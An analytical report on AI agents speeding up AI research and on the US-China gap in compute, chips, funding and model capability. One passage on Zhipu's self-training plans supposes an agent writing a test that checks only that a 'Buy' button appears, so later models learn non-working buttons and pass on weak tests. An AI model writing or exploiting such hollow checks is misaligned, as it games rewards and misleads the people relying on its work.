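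Accounts differ on how much of the work the agent did. 东方财富网's *智谱GLM公开国内大模型首个RSI实践* (2026) credits it with designing, debugging and optimizing the serving system, and calls this the first such case in production that a Chinese developer has made public. 华尔街见闻 says the agent worked alongside engineers, who set the goals, built the feedback tools and reviewed risky changes. The threefold gain is relative to the first version on unfamiliar chips, which probably left a lot of room for improvement. Zhipu hasn't shown how much its engineers would have improved the system in the same two weeks without the agent.

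OpenAI's agents do poorly at code for serving models, which makes Zhipu's success with similar work surprising. Dense feedback may partly explain it. The results also aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counted how often agents finished tasks unaided, while Zhipu described a project in which people helped throughout.

Faster serving can also speed up training, because a model generates a huge number of attempts during reinforcement learning. Zhipu also expects the agent's engineering work to provide training data for later models. Its founder, Tang Jie, said that real recursive self-improvement was still far off but a minimal loop had appeared, in which "the model optimizes the system, and the system serves the model".

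### Zhipu's plan for self-training

Zhipu also mentioned "fully self-training" in a Hong Kong filing. The name implies that the aim is for models to train themselves, which would go far beyond helping engineers with a serving system. A September headline from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 linked the method to GLM-6.0, a future model.

The filing is good evidence that Zhipu intends to pursue self-training, but it is less useful for judging how much the company will spend on it. Zhipu set aside 60% of the proceeds for a category that includes both self-training and general computing capacity, so it could spend most of that money on ordinary training or on serving customers.

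Zhipu already has agents that build training tasks and improve its infrastructure. To train a model with no human help, it would also need agents that can identify which abilities the model lacks and judge whether a reward measures the right thing. Otherwise, mistakes could build up from one model to the next. For example, an agent might write a web page test that checks whether a "Buy" button appears but not whether it works. The next model could then learn to make buttons that do nothing and write similar tests for its successor, whereas a person would catch the mistake by clicking the button.

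### The limit on the speed-up

Even a very fast agent can't speed up a whole project much if it does only part of the work. Let *a* be the share of the work that agents speed up, measured by how long it used to take, and let *s* be how many times faster they do it. If the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains from faster parts, and the same calculation applies to research projects. If a project used to take ten weeks and agents can now do five weeks of that work ten times faster, those five weeks shrink to half a week. The whole project then takes 5.5 weeks, which is about 1.8 times faster. If agents can do nine of the ten weeks' work at that speed, the project takes 1.9 weeks, which is about 5.3 times faster.

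| Share of work that agents speed up | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Agents take no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

When agents do only half the work and are already fast, making them another ten times faster speeds up the research very little, because the other half takes as long as before. Giving agents a larger share of the work would help much more. OpenAI's finding that agents do very little high-level planning therefore matters more than how many hours they run.

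The work that agents can't do also takes up a growing share of people's time. In the project that now takes 1.9 weeks, the one week of unautomated work has grown from a tenth of the job to more than half. Anthropic has already seen this with code review, which became a bottleneck once Claude began producing so much code. Claude now also reviews every proposed change, which eases the bottleneck but doesn't remove it. In a test on past changes, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude's website.

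The same reasoning helps explain the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, examined what the rise implies if work other than coding holds engineers back. If every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time, even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of code. For the amount of code to rise eightfold, coding must have taken at least seven-eighths of the time, or agents must have sped up the other work too.

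Or engineers may be producing code they previously wouldn't have bothered to write. In one example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one kind of error. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, so the fixes probably wouldn't have been made without Claude. They are useful, but they don't amount to four years of Anthropic's most important research done in a few weeks. In the discussion of Kwa's analysis, one person described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones only about as often.

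METR's estimate of 1.9 is plausible by this arithmetic. A laboratory would reach it if agents did slightly more than half its work ten times faster, or about 70% of its work three times faster.

### Whether experiments need too much compute

Agents can't easily speed up some parts of AI research, such as waiting for experiments to finish. Suppose a researcher spends four days writing code, waits four days for a training run and spends two days interpreting the results. An agent that codes ten times as fast would cut the total from 10 days to 6.4, making the whole process about 1.6 times as fast. The researcher could run several experiments at once, but that takes more chips.

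OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and their share of the compute it tracked fell sharply. Over the following week, researchers' use of other models took up about 85% of the compute this had freed. The researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments to run, as one would expect if chips were scarce.

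It is also hard to tell whether some of the reported gains came from agents or from additional chips. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, and that number had risen along with their use of Codex. But as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the company's compute had also grown substantially.

Still, a shortage of chips doesn't have to stop the loop, because agents can help researchers get more from the chips they have. Zhipu's faster serving system is a direct example. Anthropic's test of code optimization also suggests this is possible, although the company warns that a 52-fold gain on a small program with a lot of room for improvement does not mean that real training will go 52 times faster. Optimization also runs out eventually, because once an agent has stopped a chip from repeating a calculation, it can't save that time again.

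Choosing better experiments could save even more compute. If one experiment in ten produces a useful result, and better judgment raises that to two in ten, each useful result takes half as much compute. But agents are still weak at choosing experiments. Researchers can also test ideas on small models, as long as the results hold for large ones, though Anthropic's supervision project showed that they sometimes don't.

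Compute will therefore probably slow the loop rather than stop it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust. Anthropic expects that if AI eventually automated all the research, the supply of compute and how efficiently models used it would determine the pace.

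### Whether progress keeps accelerating

A laboratory that doubles its research speed doesn't necessarily keep getting faster. If each advance takes twice as much research as the previous one, research speed has to double with each advance just to keep them coming at the same rate. Progress accelerates only if agents speed up research by more than this, either by taking over more of the work or by working faster.

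Anthropic thinks agents will probably speed up AI research. It argues that this research rarely depends on sudden insights and mostly consists of making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents are good at. Even if agents never learn to choose research directions well, the company says, each person will be able to direct far more work. Amdahl's law limits the speedup, because the people who set directions and check results will eventually have more to decide than they can handle. Anthropic already reports that its employees come up with far more ideas and projects than it can pursue. Its more ambitious scenario depends on models being able to learn research judgment like any other skill.

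Yao Shunyu of Tencent expected self-learning to bring gradual change and saw it as a collection of different problems, each with its own data and rewards. This is a good reason to expect uneven progress. A coding agent can learn from thousands of tests a day, but a laboratory may need months to find out whether it chose the right research direction, and each choice produces only one result.

The wide gap between the performance of OpenAI's agents at monitoring and at writing serving code is what one would expect from Yao's account. METR's estimate is also consistent with his account, because research can speed up a great deal without a sudden jump. If the pace doubled each year, research would be eight times as fast after three years, although no single month would look like a turning point.

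Measuring Anthropic's rate of progress again in late 2027 would help show whether agents sped up its research once or keep accelerating it. If the company were still improving its models at about twice the 2024–25 rate, agents would have made research faster without making it accelerate further. Improvement at four times the 2024–25 rate would be much stronger evidence of a self-reinforcing loop, if METR could again rule out extra compute as the cause.

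## Chips, electricity and money on each side

The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, mainly because the US government restricts which chips China can buy and Chinese factories can't yet make enough good ones. Electricity is less of a problem for China. Its laboratories have begun to raise large sums, but their money buys less compute because suppliers can't legally sell them the best chips.

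### What compute buys

A laboratory must divide its chips among larger training runs, more experiments, and more agents running at once. If customers use 80,000 of a laboratory's 100,000 chips, 20,000 are left for research. A rival with 200,000 chips and the same customer demand would have 120,000 left, which is six times the research compute from twice the chips.

Agents increase demand for computing power because one task can require hundreds of calls to the model. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold each year, while the computing power of all AI chips sold is growing about 2.5-fold, so Anthropic is taking a growing share of the supply.

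### Each country's share

Analysts compare different AI chips by converting them into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip that began shipping in 2022) that could do the same amount of arithmetic. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips had gone since 2022. It found that 72% of the computing power had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself.

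Six months earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) had counted chips by owner. It estimated how many chips each manufacturer had sold, then divided them among buyers using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, while Google alone owned about 25%.

That count leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Adding those chips would raise the Chinese share from 5% to about 8%, which narrows the gap between the two estimates.

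| Period | United States | China | What Epoch counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Performance of large chip clusters, by location |
| End of 2025 | Over 70%, held by five companies | Just over 5% | Chips by owner, without smuggling or foreign rental |
| 2022 to October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Chips by destination, from customs and production data |

The methods differ too much for the table to show a trend. The national totals also can't be used to compare OpenAI with DeepSeek, because they include a lot of compute that leading laboratories don't use (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*).

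In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the compute at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on each building to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Blurred fans and water vapor suggested which buildings were running. Combining this with Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the campus has 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The campus is probably among the largest in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much compute.

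### What Chinese insiders say

At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, said that American compute "may overall exceed ours by one to two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times, according to ChinaTalk. Epoch's figures imply a ratio between 7 and 14, which fits the bottom of Lin's range. A hundredfold gap between the two countries is hard to reconcile with any of these estimates, but it is more plausible for research compute at particular laboratories. Lin said that serving customers used up most of his team's chips. As with the two laboratories above, that can turn a moderate gap in chips into a much larger gap in research compute.

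The leaked transcript of DeepSeek's investor meeting in May also covers the company's computing resources. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* checks the transcript's hardware claims against technical papers and supply-chain data instead of accepting them as disclosures. This caution is sensible because the transcript is still unauthenticated, which makes any chip count from it too unreliable to compare with Epoch's estimates. Liang Wenfeng's general complaint is easier to believe. In the translation published by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, he says OpenAI and Anthropic started earlier, "with more capital and more cards", meaning chips.

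### American export controls

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the limits in October 2023. In April 2025 it began requiring a license even for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. Official sales paused, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power.

President Trump loosened the controls in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell the H200, a much better chip, to approved Chinese customers. Beijing then held up the sales. IFP, an American think tank, reports that Nvidia had produced about 250,000 H200s by early March 2026, when it paused production to wait for Chinese import approvals. Later that month Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said China had granted approvals and production would restart. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets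 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that Chinese buyers were still avoiding American chips in September, even where licenses existed.

CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against these exports because three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029. That argument depends on how many chips are exported. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the 250,000 that Nvidia had made by March would provide computing power equal to more than a quarter of Huawei's expected output for 2026. That would help Chinese laboratories but leave most of the gap.

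Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also generally rent American chips in data centers outside China. On November 15, BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, announced a rule against this that took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China. It also requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on, but it exempts American-owned users.

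Malaysia may be on the list because of a discrepancy in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling, though it isn't proof.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates what might happen next. It compares the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including rented chips:

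- **Strict enforcement.** If Washington enforces its limits on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses, the American advantage in 2027 doubles from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 it reaches 17 times if Chinese chip production expands slowly, or falls to 5 times if production expands quickly.
- **A commercial deal.** If Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the advantage peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to between 3 and 5 times by 2030.

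Rhodium thinks a mixed outcome between the two is most likely. It estimates that enforcement will make the most difference over the next year or two, and that Chinese factories will matter more toward the end of the decade.

Huang and other critics argue that tighter controls only speed up China's move to its own chips. They are partly right. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chips now have more than half of the Chinese market. But if Huawei won the whole market and couldn't make enough chips, Chinese laboratories would still be short of compute.

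### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100 equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter alone, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the whole year.

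Memory is the main bottleneck. An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the data. China makes very little HBM. Epoch estimates that half of Huawei's chips this year use slower memory instead, and that another 430,000 rely mostly on a stockpile of foreign HBM that Huawei will use up this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

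*The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) seems to contradict this by concluding that China's existing chipmaking machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. But Huawei's main AI chips each contain two logic dies, so 1.5 million chips already require 3 million dies. The two estimates are compatible if Huawei can print the dies but can't get enough memory to go with them. Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States and its allies to restrict China's purchases and upgrades of older lithography machines, because they expect Huawei to print huge quantities of advanced chips otherwise.

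Huawei's chips are also weaker. Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as much arithmetic as Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its data, which often limits how fast a model can generate text. The 950DT, the better of the 950's two versions, has half the B300's bandwidth and probably costs about half as much, so it could be reasonably good value for running agents, even though it is much worse for training.

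But Epoch expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of its 950DT chips in 2026, and Hart reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000, half of that supply, at a new data center in Inner Mongolia. Each chip is equivalent to roughly half an H100, so DeepSeek would get about 80,000 H100 equivalents, as much as the Huawei campus that Cottier and Bye studied. If the report is right, DeepSeek could get much more compute, but other Chinese laboratories would have to compete for the rest of the chips.

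Zhipu already uses more than 100,000 Chinese chips in the cluster that its agent helped to optimize. Zhipu hasn't disclosed enough to convert that number exactly, but if the chips matched Huawei's 910C, the cluster would equal about 76,000 H100s. The cluster runs a finished model, which is easier than training a new one. Li reports that Nvidia still leads in training frontier models, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this partly to unstable, poorly documented and buggy software for Chinese chips, a problem Zhipu's engineers also encountered.

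According to Hart, the Chinese government aims to have 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. If the target refers to 16-bit arithmetic, a common standard for AI, it amounts to about 10 million H100s for the whole country, less than half of what Nvidia is shipping in 2026.

### Electricity

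China has an advantage in electricity, but it is of limited use while chips are scarce. Yao Shunyu of Tencent told the AGI-Next audience that China had "strong advantages in electricity and infrastructure" and that its main bottlenecks were chip production, especially lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon), and software. With plenty of power, a company can also run less efficient chips and accept the larger electricity bill, but it still needs the chips.

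Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put American data center capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and Chinese capacity at over 24. They calculated the Chinese figure from more than 1,000 facilities because published estimates differed by a factor of 15. On these numbers China has 43% as much data center capacity as the United States but, by Epoch's count, only about 14% as much AI compute. Many data centers do non-AI work such as storing files and running websites, which would explain some of the difference, as would China's less efficient chips.

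Consumption shows a similar pattern. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* estimates that the United States used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in 2024 and China used 140.

American companies can buy the chips but may struggle to get enough electricity to run them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that constraints from grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are tightening. If these constraints caused severe delays, chips could sit unused in warehouses, and the American lead in chip purchases would overstate the lead in working compute. So far, American projects move faster than those in most other countries.

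### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion this year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, planned just over $53 billion across three years, or about $18 billion a year, a ninth of the average for the four American companies. Epoch found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

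DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang contributed around 20 billion yuan himself, which kept him in control, and that the deal valued the company at about 400 billion yuan. People had expected a state chip fund to lead the round. In the leaked remarks, Liang says that "the government won't give me a single cent", which is hard to reconcile with the view that DeepSeek can rely on state support.

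The Information reported on June 26 that Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked" DeepSeek into raising the money. The timing fits, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and news of DeepSeek's plan to raise up to 50 billion yuan appeared in early May. But DeepSeek had other reasons to raise money. Liang reportedly told investors that it could not afford as much high-quality training data as American laboratories, and that half of its core researchers were labeling data. Mythos may only have prompted DeepSeek to raise money sooner than rising costs would have forced it to.

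The Information reported that by July DeepSeek was raising another 50 billion yuan and considering a Shanghai listing in 2027. Its annualized revenue had reached at least $400 million. In August the same outlet put revenue for the first seven months of the year at only $70.7 million. Both figures can be true if sales were rising very steeply, because annualized revenue assumes that recent sales will continue, and a single month's revenue of about $33 million is enough to produce a figure of $400 million.

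Zhipu has raised money three times since January, according to Wallstreetcn's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*:

| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Net proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| January, initial listing | HK$116.20 | HK$4.9 billion |
| July, new shares | HK$1,588 | HK$31.4 billion |
| September, new shares and convertible bonds | HK$714 for the shares | HK$39.3 billion |

The total is about HK$75.5 billion, or almost $10 billion. Zhipu had spent all the January money and about 35% of the July money by the end of August. It then sold more shares at less than half the July price, explaining that its business was moving faster than planned and that compute takes time to deploy after a contract is signed. Zhipu probably wanted chips urgently if it accepted such a price. Yet it also described the supply of high-quality compute as relatively favorable, so in September, before the American rule on renting chips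 abroad, it seems to have been able to find capacity if it could pay.

These are large sums for young companies, but Anthropic spent more on compute in a single quarter than DeepSeek raised in its first round.

### Whether scarcity makes laboratories efficient

Lin suggested that a shortage of chips has advantages. He said that rich laboratories waste GPUs on training runs that turn out useless, while poor ones have to design their algorithms and infrastructure to work well together. In the leaked remarks, Liang similarly says that American companies have not learned to control costs because they don't have to.

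There is good evidence that Chinese laboratories economize on computing power. Zhipu, for example, adopted DeepSeek's method of ignoring less relevant text and greatly sped up its own serving system. It is harder to show that scarcity was the cause, or that American laboratories do worse. American laboratories with large compute bills also have plenty of reason to avoid wasting chips. Anthropic's bill is close to $40 billion a year at its current rate, so a 10% saving would be worth about $4 billion, more than half of DeepSeek's first funding round.

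American developers also build efficient models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small model from a Seattle nonprofit, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers achieved this by choosing their training data carefully. The result supports Lin's view that people with few chips find clever methods, in the United States as well as in China.

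Even if scarcity produces better methods, the side with more chips can use them too. Suppose American laboratories have 7 units of compute and Chinese ones have 1, and a Chinese laboratory publishes a method that gets twice as much out of each chip. Once both sides adopt it, they have the equivalent of 14 units and 2, so the ratio is still 7 to 1. To catch up through efficiency alone, Chinese laboratories would need methods seven times as efficient as the American ones and would have to keep them secret. They publish more of their methods than American laboratories do, so the exchange of methods probably favors the Americans.

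Shared methods still help the side with less compute reach a fixed goal. If building a useful coding agent takes 4 units of compute, American laboratories can build one immediately, and Chinese laboratories can do so once efficiency gains have cut the requirement to 1 unit. Many customers only need an agent that is good enough. These gains help less in reaching AGI first, because by the time a laboratory catches up, its rivals can use their extra compute to train something better or run more agents on research.

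Some savings don't transfer between companies. Zhipu's fixes to software for Chinese chips, for example, don't much help a company that uses Nvidia's. Research on new ideas may also need fewer chips than large training runs do. Liang reportedly said that free exploration of problems such as continual learning "doesn't burn cards" because what it needs is ideas. That is plausible for the first stage, but a laboratory must eventually test promising ideas on a large model, and a laboratory with spare chips can test more of them. Yao praised Chinese efficiency, saying that Chinese teams could do better with very few GPUs "once a paradigm emerges", but he said that leading a new paradigm was the problem China still had to solve.

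## How far apart the two countries' models are, and how followers catch up

On general benchmarks, the best Chinese model in December 2026 is about three months behind the best American models on sale. Tests that developers can't prepare for usually show a larger gap. Including American laboratories' unreleased models would also make the gap larger.

### Measuring a gap in months

To express a gap in months, an analyst finds when one of the leader's models first reached the follower's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.33 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, when it came out on July 16, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had scored slightly lower in February, at 156.22, and GPT-5.4 Pro passed K3's score on March 5, with 158.55. K3 was therefore 133 days, or a little over four months, behind.

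That figure is imprecise because Epoch AI gives K3's score a 90% range of 154.74 to 159.70. The gap was seven months if the bottom of the range is right, since OpenAI had matched that score by December 2025, but less than three months if the top is right, since nobody matched that score until late April.

The table applies the same method to other Chinese models, using Epoch's data from September 1, 2026. The last column compares each model with the highest-scoring American model on the day it came out.

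| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model to match it | Days behind | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 34 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 229 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 173 | 6.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 140 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 159 | 8.2 |
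| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 | 5.2 |

Measuring the gap backward from the follower's release tends to make it look smaller, because leaders improve in jumps. R1 scored well above OpenAI's first reasoning models of September 2024 but below o1, which came out in December, so it counts as only 34 days behind. Measuring forward from o1 to the first Chinese model that matched it, in July 2025, gives a gap of 220 days.

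Months are a better measure of the gap than percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reports a finding from Stanford's AI Index that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7%. On Epoch's index, K3 was 3.2% behind Claude Fable 5, but that percentage depends on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. Subtracting 100 from every score would leave the ranking and the dates unchanged but turn 3.2% into 8.2%.

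### Where things stood at the end of 2026

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set the index's record of 174 on November 9, up from 169. GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied it. Epoch's trend line had predicted about 168 for that week. The frontier normally rises 14 points a year, so Fable 5.2 arrived about five months ahead of the trend.

Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag over that period at seven months, with a range of four to 14.

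Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different scale, the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier. The gap had been 52 days when Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on October 23, and 64 days when it published the weights on November 4. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, so it is largest just before a new release.

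Raschka compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, about three months further behind than the leading Chinese open model.

A lag of three months can also mean a large difference in ability. Fable 5.1 scored 166 on Epoch's index, so a model at its level would be 8 points behind Fable 5.2. Progress of 8 points usually takes about seven months, but the American laboratories made that gain in ten weeks.

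The US government's evaluations have mostly shown larger gaps. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, and concluded that it was about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Epoch's scores put the same model 260 days behind, or about eight and a half months, so the government's figure doesn't seem to result from an unusual choice of tests. But when V4 Pro came out in April, the Chinese models GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 both scored higher on Epoch's index.

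CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed, compared with step 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 got through about 60% as many steps as the American models but did much less than 60% as much work, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

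K3.1 Pro has since done better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, so the lag in this field is four to five months. In July AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

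### Time horizons

A benchmark score doesn't tell a manager what work an agent can take on. METR's time horizons are an attempt to do that. METR has skilled people attempt each of its tasks, mostly in software, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log *h* − log *t*)</sup>)

Here *P* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *P* = 0.5. Suppose *h* is four hours and β is 0.6, using logarithms to base 2. The agent would succeed on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon would be 48 minutes.

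A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours, not to how long an agent works alone, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between four-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

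The human times come from people new to the project, like a contractor on the first day. Someone who knew the code would often be much faster. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

Long time horizons are hard to measure because few of the test tasks are long enough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and called the results "harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

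METR has tested few Chinese models, which makes it hard to compare the two countries. It found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024, a lag of more than half a year. It added Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 but no other Chinese model through May 2026, so any estimate of the time-horizon gap for K3 or K3.1 Pro would be a guess.

### Why the measures disagree

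American laboratories use some of their models internally for months before selling them. In April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which narrowly beat the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 on one index. But the forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts the true gap at about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, whereas Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only weeks before releasing it. K2.6's completion date is a guess, but the gap is probably wider than the release dates indicate, because a laboratory short of customers and chips has little reason to hold back its best model.

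The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. If a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in the training data, or the developer can train on very similar tasks. American developers can do this too, but the wider gap on private benchmarks suggests that open-model developers do it more. The gap may also be wider because the private benchmarks happen to test harder skills. But DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse on CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested, which is consistent with the first explanation.

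A developer can also choose which results to publish. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 lost to Claude Fable 5, the best American model, on about two-thirds of the tests, even though Moonshot chose which ones to report.

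Cost changes the comparison in China's favor. Running K3.1 Pro on a task from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index costs $2.11 on average. 송 (2026), writing for the Korean news site Wikitree, calculates that Claude Opus 5.5 costs 2.8 times as much, or about $5.90. Customers would wait longer for K3.1 Pro, though, because it is slower than average and wrote 150 million tokens during the test, against a median of 87 million (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

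The forum user louismegatron argued that, among older models, two attempts by a Chinese model often matched one by the American leader on METR's tasks. That calculation overestimates the benefit of a second attempt because it treats the attempts as independent. In METR's results, GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks near its time horizon every time, so a second attempt at those would not have helped.

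Real work is harder than any of these tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch gave those two models and four others tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

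METR's November tests had a similar result for work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A lead of several points matters little to an employer if neither the American nor the Chinese model can do a job unsupervised, but it matters a great deal if one is just good enough and the other isn't.

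### Copying what works

A follower can move faster than a leader because it knows what is possible. If a laboratory tries ten equally expensive ways to teach a model to reason and only one works, a competitor that can identify that one spends a tenth as much. OpenAI showed its first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable open model 130 days later. SemiAnalysis found that open models had taken longer to match the previous generation. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and DeepSeek V3 roughly equaled it that December, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on a set of benchmarks from that period.

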